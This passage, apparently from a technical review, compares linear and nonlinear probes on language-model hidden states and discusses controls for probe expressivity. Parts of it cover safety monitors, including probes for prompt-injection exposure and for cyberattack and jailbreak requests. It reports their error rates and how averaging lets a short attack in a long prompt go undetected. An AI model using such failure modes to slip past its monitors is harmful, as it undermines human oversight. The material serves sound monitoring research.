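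They still concluded that the MLP adds nothing meaningful, because its confidence interval overlapped the linear probe's in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. This test is too strict to detect a small gain. With 100 held-out questions, the interval for the linear probe on Llama 3 8B runs from 0.74 to 0.86, so two intervals of that width would still overlap if the MLP scored 0.04 higher. Both probes also score the same questions, so an interval for the difference between them would be narrower. Since the average gain is positive in all four styles, a small real improvement seems more likely than none.

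The improvement may not depend on nonlinearity. On clinical notes, difference in means, another linear probe, beat logistic regression by 0.070 on the held-out questions. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression overfitted to the textbook style. The MLP may have avoided some of this overfitting because it stopped training when its validation score stopped improving, whereas the logistic regression had a fixed penalty.

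### The amount of training data

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026), a study of mathematical misconceptions, found that the MLP did worse than the linear probe on a small dataset and better on a large one. The small dataset had 565 wrong answers to school mathematics questions, each labelled with one of 23 misconceptions, such as rounding down instead of up. The probes used hidden states from six language models, taken either after the question alone or after the question and the wrong answer, which makes twelve comparisons. The MLP had a lower macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes) in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its average difference from the linear probe was −0.013.

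Their second dataset has 15,384 wrong answers to word problems, each labelled with a concept that the problem requires, such as simple interest, from a set of 25. Here the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032.

Sample size is the obvious explanation. In each round of cross-validation on the small dataset, the probes had about 450 training examples, or 20 per class. On Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP had to fit about 527,000 parameters to those examples, and the linear probe about 94,000.

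But the two datasets differ in other ways. A concept is a property of the whole problem, so all four wrong answers to a problem have the same label. When the probe reads only the question, they also have the same hidden state, which leaves 3,846 distinct examples rather than 15,384. Training length differs too, because Kavuri and colleagues ran the MLP through each dataset 20 times in batches of 64, or about 160 updates on the small dataset and 3,900 on the large one. The MLP may therefore have lost on misconceptions because it trained too briefly rather than because it overfitted. Training both probes on random subsets of the larger dataset would help separate these explanations.

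When an MLP scores lower than a linear probe, the cause must lie in how it trained or generalized, because an MLP can reproduce any linear probe exactly. If the linear score is $s$, two hidden units are enough:

$$\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s) = s .$$

MLP probes often do worse than linear ones. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probes a robot-control model for information about changes in its surroundings. In 48 comparisons, the linear probe was significantly better in 13 and the MLP in none (at the 95% level). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The linear probe's mean AUROC over four layers was 0.964, while the MLP scored between 0.892 and 0.947. Both probes were trained for ten passes at the same learning rate, which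 may have suited the linear probe better.

An MLP can also miss information that another nonlinear probe finds. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes probes that predict the numbers Llama 2 would produce when continuing a time series. A probe that handles a number's magnitude separately had 33–42% less squared error than a plain MLP with the same hidden-layer size.

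### The type of label

Changing only the label can change whether an MLP probe outperforms a linear one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how far a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, includes linear and MLP probes for several labels. The MLP was about 7 percentage points more accurate on a three-way label, but both probes reached about 80% accuracy on a two-way label for whether the model bypassed its reasoning. Both probes used hidden states compressed to 128 dimensions, which kept about half the variance, so the gap might differ on the uncompressed states.

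A nonlinear probe also can't improve much on a linear probe that is already almost perfect. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 short sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify the spatial relation. Linear probes were almost perfect, and MLPs only matched them. The test was easy because each sentence stated one of six relations outright.

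Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and probed the hidden state at that word. The label was 1 if the word fitted the answer ("True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one) and 0 otherwise. They balanced the four combinations of answer correctness and added word, so a probe could not succeed using only the answer's length or style, or only the added word.

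Their MLP had three hidden layers, with 256, 64 and 32 units, and trained on between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples from a collection called TriviaQA. The linear probes were logistic regression, difference in means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA uses the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states of the two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within classes. Compared with difference in means, it gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

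The table compares the MLP's AUROC with that of the highest-scoring linear probe on each test. The probes were not trained on HaluEval or PopQA, another collection of questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: MLP / linear | HaluEval: MLP / linear | PopQA: MLP / linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.633 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
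| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.671 | 0.573 / 0.672 |

The gains of 0.048 to 0.100 on TriviaQA are larger than those in the medical study, but they don't show that the models encode correctness nonlinearly. If a correct answer and the word "True" are each coded as $+1$, and a wrong answer and "False" as $-1$, the label is 1 exactly when the product of the two codes is $+1$. This is the XOR problem on the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, which no linear probe can solve. If a hidden state held correctness along one direction and the added word along another, both would be encoded linearly, but predicting the label would still require a nonlinear probe. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLP may be combining the two in this way.

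When the trained probes were applied to the last token of the answer, with no word added, the MLP still had an AUROC of 0.703 on Gemma, against 0.639 for logistic regression. On Llama and Qwen, the MLP was not significantly better than chance. The Llama and Qwen results are what we would expect if the MLP relied on the added word, although the change of position alone could also have caused them.

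A poorly fitted linear probe could explain part of the gain too. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) argues that simple probes are enough to detect hallucinations, and that MLPs can seem better because the linear probe's covariance matrix is badly estimated. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by fitting LDA first to 20,000 examples and then to all of them. The extra data raised its AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, which closed 41% and 25% of the gap to the MLP. Stabilising the covariance estimate further made almost no difference. Bad estimation therefore explains part of the gap at 20,000 examples, which is a large sample for probing, but not the rest.

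### Choosing and combining tokens

A probe that reads one token's hidden state can fail because the information is at another token. Garg and Shani (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They trained probes to identify one of 16 spatial relations in a caption of up to five sentences. They then changed that relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probes predicted the new one. Their score is accuracy minus chance, so its maximum is 0.938.

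At the caption's final token, the linear probe scored 0.066 and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 0.086. The difference amounts to about five of the 242 test captions. A linear probe that saw only how often each word appeared in the caption scored 0.359, and the MLP did not reach that level at any layer of CLIP. But a linear probe on the hidden states of the relation word itself scored 0.930. The word's identity was easy to read at its own position, and CLIP had lost most of it by the final token. (Garg and Shani don't take the high score as evidence that CLIP understands the relation, since the probe may simply be recognising the word.)

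If it isn't known which tokens carry the information, a probe can read every token and combine, or pool, the results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that the choice of pooling method had large effects. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which were about a million tokens long.

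The simplest probe averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j = w^\top \bar{h},$$

which is the same as a linear probe on the average hidden state $\bar{h}$. This dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is about −0.999. One alternative is to keep a moving average of the linear scores, $e_j = \tfrac12 w^\top h_j + \tfrac12 e_{j-1}$, and take its highest value. The result is linear in each token's hidden state before pooling, but the maximum makes it a nonlinear function of the whole prompt.

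These attention probes pass each hidden state through an MLP and then average the outputs, with weights that depend on the tokens. One version averages over the whole prompt, and another averages within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Probe and pooling | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless security chats |
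|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| MLP and attention, whole prompt | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| MLP and attention, highest window | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The second probe is a linear probe trained exactly like the first, but with different pooling and a newly chosen threshold at test time. With these changes, it caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts and most of the jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get around a model's safeguards, but it also raised far more false alarms. The third probe missed most attacks in long prompts even though it had an MLP, so pooling evidently matters more than nonlinearity within a token for detecting these attacks.

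The MLP may still help reduce false alarms, since the last probe raised far fewer than the second. But unlike the linear probe, the last probe also learned which tokens to weight. Adding an MLP to the first probe while keeping the plain average would isolate the MLP's effect, but the team's full table of error rates doesn't include such a probe.

The linear probes in the cyberattack comparison may have scored low because they were trained with settings chosen for much larger probes. Kramár and colleagues give this explanation for their linear probe's low score on 12 public datasets, using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. That probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the attention probe had 0.975. A logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944 on the same datasets, which reduces the attention probe's advantage from 0.161 to 0.031.

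### Test data from another source

Nonlinear gains are less predictable when the test data come from a different source. In the trivia study, the MLP beat the best linear probe in five of the six tests on new collections, by up to 0.095, but lost by 0.099 for Qwen on PopQA. On PopQA, the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic labelling counted these replies as wrong. In the medical study, the MLP kept its small gain when the writing style changed. But moving to another collection of exam questions lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.21, more than five times the MLP's gain on held-out questions.

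Transfer may also need more dimensions than the original task does. Bhandari and colleagues projected Gemma's hidden states onto the directions in which they varied most and retrained the MLP. With 16 directions, it kept 72% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA, but its score on PopQA was no longer significantly above chance. With 256 directions, transfer to PopQA was as good as with all 2,304. Methods that keep one or two directions per layer and are tested only on familiar data may therefore transfer worse than their scores suggest. However, an RFM might need fewer directions because it uses the labels to choose them.

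### Kernel readouts at different depths

The MLP comparisons give little support to the prediction that nonlinear probes help most in early layers. That prediction follows if a network makes information linear only in its later layers, as Davies and Khakzar argue for class labels. The MLP's 7-point gain on the three-way reasoning label was similar across layers, and the trivia MLP beat the linear probes at every layer tested, from the tenth onwards.

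Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, tested kernel probes at several depths of two image classifiers, the convolutional network VGG-19 and a vision transformer. For each new image, their method finds the 100 training images with the most similar hidden states and fits a kernel ridge regression to only those images, using a Laplace kernel and very little ridge regularization. The method needs no training beforehand, but every prediction requires solving a system of 100 equations.

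Mercier and Santin divided each network into five blocks and removed them one at a time from the top. Accuracy usually peaked after they had removed one or two blocks, and the vision transformer's last layer was clearly worse than its best intermediate layer. They think the last layers become too specialised to the network's own output layer. They did not fit linear or MLP probes at the same depths, so these results show where a kernel probe works best but not where it outperforms those probes.

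Mercier and Santin compare the kernel method with other probes only on the final features of a third image network, ResNet-18. The MLP did moderately better than the linear probe, and the kernel method matched or exceeded both. This is encouraging for kernel probes, especially as Mercier and Santin did little tuning. But they took all their images from one small benchmark, CIFAR-10, and have not tried the method on large language models.

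### Gaussian process and polynomial probes

A Gaussian process probe, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a measure of uncertainty to a kernel probe. It starts from a probability distribution over possible scoring functions, in which $K(h, h')$ is the covariance between the scores of $h$ and $h'$. Labelled examples then narrow the distribution. In the simplest version, each label is a true score plus noise with variance $\lambda$. The average of the remaining functions is exactly the kernel ridge predictor, and their variance at a new hidden state $h$ is

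$$\sigma^2(h) = K(h,h) - k(h)^\top (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} k(h),$$

where $k(h)$ lists the similarities between $h$ and the training examples.

Take the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ again, with a bandwidth of 2 and $\lambda = 0.1$. A kernel probe gives a score of zero at $(0,0)$, where the four examples cancel out, and almost exactly zero at $(10,10)$, which is far from all of them. The variance separates the two cases:

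| Point | Score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, a training example | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| $(10, 10)$ | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A monitor could send an unfamiliar prompt to a person when the variance is high. But the formula contains no labels, so the variance can't show that nearby examples have conflicting labels. Mercier and Santin use the square root of the same expression, without the noise term, to bound the error of their kernel predictor.

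Polynomial probes instead add nonlinear terms to a linear score one degree at a time:

$$s_1(h) = b + w^\top h, \qquad s_2(h) = s_1(h) + h^\top A h, \qquad \dots$$

The matrix $A$ holds a weight for every pair of coordinates, and a third-degree term would add a weight for every triple. Truncating the polynomial means stopping after one of these terms. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2025) applies this idea to safety monitoring, and Kramár and colleagues describe the method as a cascade of probes that require increasing amounts of compute. The monitor can compute $s_1$ for every prompt and compute $s_2$ only when $s_1$ is too close to the threshold to be reliable.

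The second-degree term is expensive if it weights every pair of coordinates separately, but much cheaper if $A$ has low rank, because then

$$h^\top A h = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r (u_r^\top h)^2 ,$$

which takes only $R$ inner products. The product of two coordinates needs just two squares, since $h_1 h_2 = \tfrac14 (h_1 + h_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (h_1 - h_2)^2$. Unlike a kernel probe, a polynomial probe doesn't have to store its training examples. But its squared terms can grow very large on inputs far from the training data, where a Laplace kernel's score would fade to zero.

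### RFM probes against MLP probes

No published study appears to compare RFM and MLP probes on the same hidden states and labels. Their gains over linear probes can't replace a direct comparison, because they were measured on different models and datasets and against different linear baselines. Pasternak compared RFMs with neural networks, but on modular arithmetic rather than hidden states. Mercier and Santin compared a kernel with an MLP on the features of an image network, but unlike an RFM's, their kernel doesn't learn which directions matter.

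A fair test would give both probes the same number of tuning runs and include a well-tuned linear probe and a plain Laplace kernel. It would also vary the number of training examples, since the misconception results suggest the ranking could depend on it. The trivia label would be a useful case because it resembles a product, and an RFM may need its full kernel score, not just its top direction, to predict a product.

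## Controls on probe expressivity

When an MLP or RFM probe beats a linear one, the extra accuracy may come from information that a linear probe can't extract, or from computation done by the probe itself. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe might memorise which label goes with which word or prompt. It might also compute the label from features that the model represents for other purposes, as an MLP can when it combines the correctness of an answer with the word "True" or "False". Most existing controls target memorisation and are much less useful against this kind of computation.

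### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control for part-of-speech tagging gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real ones and with similar frequencies. A word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs, in training and test sentences alike. Grammar is no help, so a probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and remember the tag. They then define

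$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, using about 40,000 training sentences. On its first layer, accuracy was as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
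| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar nonlinearly. Shrinking the MLP removed much of its ability to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain MLP probes, but it did not reliably help.

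The MLP's advantage was larger when the probe had to find each word's head, the word it depends on syntactically. An MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which extends the linear probe to pairs of words. After Hewitt and Liang chose settings to raise selectivity, the MLP still scored higher, with 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that some information about syntax is not available to a bilinear function.

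The probes' errors also suggest a problem that selectivity doesn't measure. The MLP often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate cues, that the word looks plural and that it is a name. If so, the MLP was doing its own computation rather than memorising.

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on a control task and so looked unselective, although its other tests suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's own results show that control accuracy also depends on which hidden states the probe reads. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with an untrained version of the network,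 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Control accuracy therefore partly reflects how easily a probe can identify a word from its hidden state. This matters most when comparing layers or models, and less when comparing two probes on the same hidden states.

A probe can have high selectivity because the real labels contain a shortcut that random labels lack. For example, when the labels record only whether a prompt contains an added instruction, a probe that detects the extra sentence will do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

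A control has to test for the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled controls, by an average of about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

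For prompt-level probes, random labels measure memorising only if they follow something that recurs in both the training and test data, such as a topic or a template. If every prompt occurs once and gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on the test prompts, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

### The selectivity gap in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT, a 2018 language model, to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They compared a ridge-regularised linear probe with an MLP of 64 hidden units. The probes predicted either a word's inflection, such as past tense, or its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"). Their linear separability gap is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's, which we can rearrange as

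$$\text{gap} = \big(A^{\text{real}}_{\text{MLP}} - A^{\text{real}}_{\text{linear}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{control}}_{\text{MLP}} - A^{\text{control}}_{\text{linear}}\big),$$

where $A$ is accuracy. The average gap was negative for both properties. For lexemes it was consistently negative even though the MLP was usually slightly more accurate. Inflection varied more, with a gap near zero in some models.

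Li and Subramani interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. But the gap compares the MLP's gain over a linear probe on the real labels with its gain on random labels, and the real labels can leave much less room for improvement. In English, linear accuracy on inflection was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, so the MLP could gain at most about 0.1 on the real labels. Inflection selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6, so accuracy on the random labels was far lower and had more room to rise. When the real labels are this easy, almost any MLP that memorises better than a linear probe will have a negative gap, even if its whole gain on the real labels is genuine.

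The lexeme results have a different problem. Selectivity was close to zero for both probes, but learning that "walked" belongs to "walk" is largely a matter of recognising a word and remembering its class, so the control is nearly the same task with different answers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already objected to control tasks on these grounds in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that remembering words is part of knowing a language, and that a lookup table with no learned parameters would be the best possible "probe" on a control task.

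### How much linear and kernel probes can memorise

The objection applies to linear probes too, because they can memorise. On ELMo, a linear probe gave the right random tag for 71% of words, and Hewitt and Liang remark on its "significant capacity for memorization". With few training examples, a linear probe can memorise every label.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the training hidden states, each with $k$ coordinates. If $n \le k$ and no row is a combination of the others, then $XX^\top$ is invertible, and the weights

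$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y \qquad \text{give} \qquad Xw = y$$

for any labels $y$ whatsoever. A linear probe on 400 prompts and 4,096 coordinates can therefore reproduce every one of the $2^{400}$ ways of splitting the prompts into two classes. So can a Laplace kernel probe without a ridge, as long as the hidden states are distinct.

The two differ only when there is more data. For $n$ points in general position (with no special alignments), a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the share of two-class labellings that a linear probe with a constant can separate:

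$$2^{\,1-n} \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n-1}{j}.$$

A linear probe with a bias term on 4,096 coordinates can fit every binary labeling of up to 4,097 examples in general position. It can fit exactly half of the labelings at 8,194 examples, and almost none at slightly larger numbers. A Laplace kernel probe can fit every labeling of any number of distinct examples.

The benchmarks in Beaglehole and colleagues' *Aggregate and conquer* fall on both sides of this threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could fit almost no random labelling of HaluEval's 12,051 training prompts, but almost any random labelling of FAVA's 7,360. Linear and kernel probes can both fit any labelling of the 550 training prompts in HaluEval-Wild or the few dozen in AgentHarm.

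A ridge penalty limits both kinds of probe, and it allows a comparison on one scale. Let $G$ be $XX^\top$ for a linear probe without a constant, or the kernel matrix $\mathbf{K}$ for a kernel probe. The scores on the training rows are $G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, and the effective degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i + \lambda},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. This roughly counts how many independent patterns of labels the probe can follow. On the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 1.95 for the linear probe and 3.55 for a Laplace kernel with a bandwidth of 2, out of a maximum of 4. Counting parameters would be misleading. A kernel probe trained on 400 prompts has 400 coefficients and a linear probe has 4,097 weights, yet the kernel probe is the more flexible of the two. For an RFM, even the degrees of freedom are too low, because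 the formula treats $M$ as fixed when the RFM has already used the labels to choose it.

Linear probes can memorise, so the case for them is that their output is always one weighted sum, which a later layer of the model could also compute easily.

### Mutual information and the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the number of bits that a hidden state $h$ reveals about a label $y$:

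$$I(y; h) = \mathcal{H}(y) - \mathcal{H}(y \mid h).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $\mathcal{H}(y \mid h)$ is what remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe that assigns probabilities $q(y \mid h)$ gives a bound,

$$I(y;h) \;\ge\; \mathcal{H}(y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y \mid h)\big].$$

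The bound is lower than the true value by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe narrows this gap, and with unlimited test data, no probe can give a bound that exceeds the true value.

The four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ are again equally likely, and the label is the product of the coordinates. The best linear (logistic) probe assigns a probability of one half every time, so its loss is 1 bit per example and its lower bound on the mutual information is zero. A nonlinear probe that assigns the correct label a probability near 1 gives a bound of nearly 1 bit, and the true value is 1 bit. On this view, choosing the linear probe would mean mismeasuring the information.

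By this argument, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, which need not be the largest probe. An MLP that overfits a few hundred examples gives a worse bound than a linear probe. Even an accurate probe can give a poor bound if it assigns very high probability to its wrong answers.

Their reasoning awkwardly implies, as they acknowledge, that BERT's hidden states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text does, provided no two inputs produce the same hidden state. A hidden state $h$ is computed from the sentence $s$, and processing can't create information, so $I(y;h) \le I(y;s)$. The two sides are equal when every input has a distinct hidden state, because the sentence can then be recovered from $h$ in principle. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct.

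That settles whether the information is present, but it makes probing pointless. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on its text, so every layer that preserves the text contains this information, even if the model has not yet begun to compute whether the prompt is harmful. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't define ease of extraction.

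They also propose a baseline called a control function, which replaces each hidden state $h$ with a fixed vector $c(h)$ for the word. The gain from context is $I(y;h) - I(y;c(h))$. In 11 languages, they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best on validation data. For English parts of speech, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fixed vectors left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits. But the estimated gain was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, since $c(h)$ is a function of $h$.

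Errors in the two probes explain the impossible values. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the estimate is accurate when both probes come about equally close to the true probabilities. The Turkish result shows that this condition can fail even after a careful search. It is sound advice to use the best probe when measuring mutual information, but a researcher can't know how far the best available probe is from the best possible one.

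### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states. Their measure is the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This length reflects both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to achieve that performance.

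In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m}\ \sum_{j=t_{b-1}+1}^{t_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of blocks, block $b$ ends at label $t_b$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_{b-1}$ labels. A probe that learns quickly gets a short code. Suppose there are 400 prompts with two classes, in blocks that end at 50, 100, 200 and 400, and compare two probes by the typical (geometric mean) probability that each gives the correct label:

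| | Labels 51–100 | Labels 101–200 | Labels 201–400 | Total code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 96 bits |
| Slow learner | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 160 bits |

The slow learner is better by the end, so it would score better in an ordinary comparison on a final test set, but it needs a code two-thirds longer.

An alternative, the variational code, sends the probe itself and then the labels. Its length is

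$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is an agreed starting distribution over the probe's weights and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the cost of describing the probe.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the online code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. On the first recurrent layer it was about five times as long (515 kilobits against 96). Across ten probe settings on the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also prunes the probe as it trains. On the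 first recurrent layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's last two layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length still depends on the probe as well as the hidden states, and it changes with the type of probe, the starting distribution and the division into blocks. This is useful for comparing linear and nonlinear probes, because a nonlinear probe that needs more data gets a shorter code only if its later predictions are good enough to make up for it. Code length doesn't rule out shortcuts, however. If an added instruction reveals the label, a probe will learn it from a handful of prompts and the code will be very short.

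A kernel probe with a fixed kernel has a convenient version of this measure. If the labels are true scores plus Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$, as in the Gaussian process probe, then up to a constant the code length is

$$\tfrac12\, y^\top(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}y + \tfrac12 \log\det(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I),$$

which is the online code with labels sent one at a time. The formula would flatter an RFM by leaving out the cost of learning $M$ from the same labels. An online code that reran every round of the RFM on each growing set of labels would include it.

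### A kernelised structural probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to control expressivity by holding the number of parameters fixed. They started from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to look for syntax trees in hidden states. It learns a matrix $B$ for which the distance

$$r_{ij} = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

is close to $\Delta_{ij}$, the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. A standard algorithm then builds a tree by linking all the words with the smallest total distance.

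White and colleagues replaced this distance with one derived from a kernel. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$, the squared distance becomes

$$d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\big(-r_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

The probe still learns only $B$, so it has as many parameters as the linear one. It was tested on a multilingual version of BERT with up to 12,000 sentences per language. The tree score is the percentage of links the probe got right, and the rank correlation compares the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

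| Language | Tree score, linear | Tree score, RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe built significantly better trees in all six languages. White and colleagues inferred that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

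These scores don't support that inference. The RBF distance always increases when $r_{ij}$ does, so for any given $B$ the two probes put the pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building algorithm and the rank correlation use only that order, so a linear probe with the same $B$ can produce any tree that the RBF probe can. The improvement must come from a better $B$ found in training.

The training objective suggests a reason for this result. Both probes minimise the average of $|\Delta_{ij} - d_{ij}|$ (with $r_{ij}$ in place of $d_{ij}$ for the linear probe), but the RBF distance can never exceed $\sqrt2$. It can match a true distance of 1, but for larger distances it can only push the words as far apart as possible. In effect, the RBF probe learns which words are direct neighbours in the tree, which is what the tree score rewards. The linear probe must also fit the distances between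 remote words. White and colleagues suggest that the RBF probe's focus on nearby words may partly explain why it did better on trees than on rank correlation.

The polynomial kernel is a fairer test of nonlinear encoding because it can change the order of the distances. It improved the tree score in English and Tamil and lowered it in the other four languages.

They also argue that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others. The two formulas match up to a constant if every $Bh_i$ has length 1 and attention applies the same matrix to both words, but attention actually uses two different matrices. The resemblance suggests a hypothesis about what BERT uses, which only interventions on the hidden states could test.

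Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the results and found the description of the distance unclear. They applied a nonlinear function to each word's vector before taking the distance, $\lVert \phi(Bh_i) - \phi(Bh_j)\rVert$. Their printed RBF formula turns each word into a single number, which would allow only unbranched trees, so their code probably applied the function to each coordinate separately. Such a probe can order the pairs differently from a linear one. On English text, using the last layer, it scored 69.7 against the linear probe's 66.7 for BERT, and 60.8 against 60.1 for the larger BERT. They report no significance tests, so this is at most mild evidence for nonlinear structure in the smaller model.

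### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

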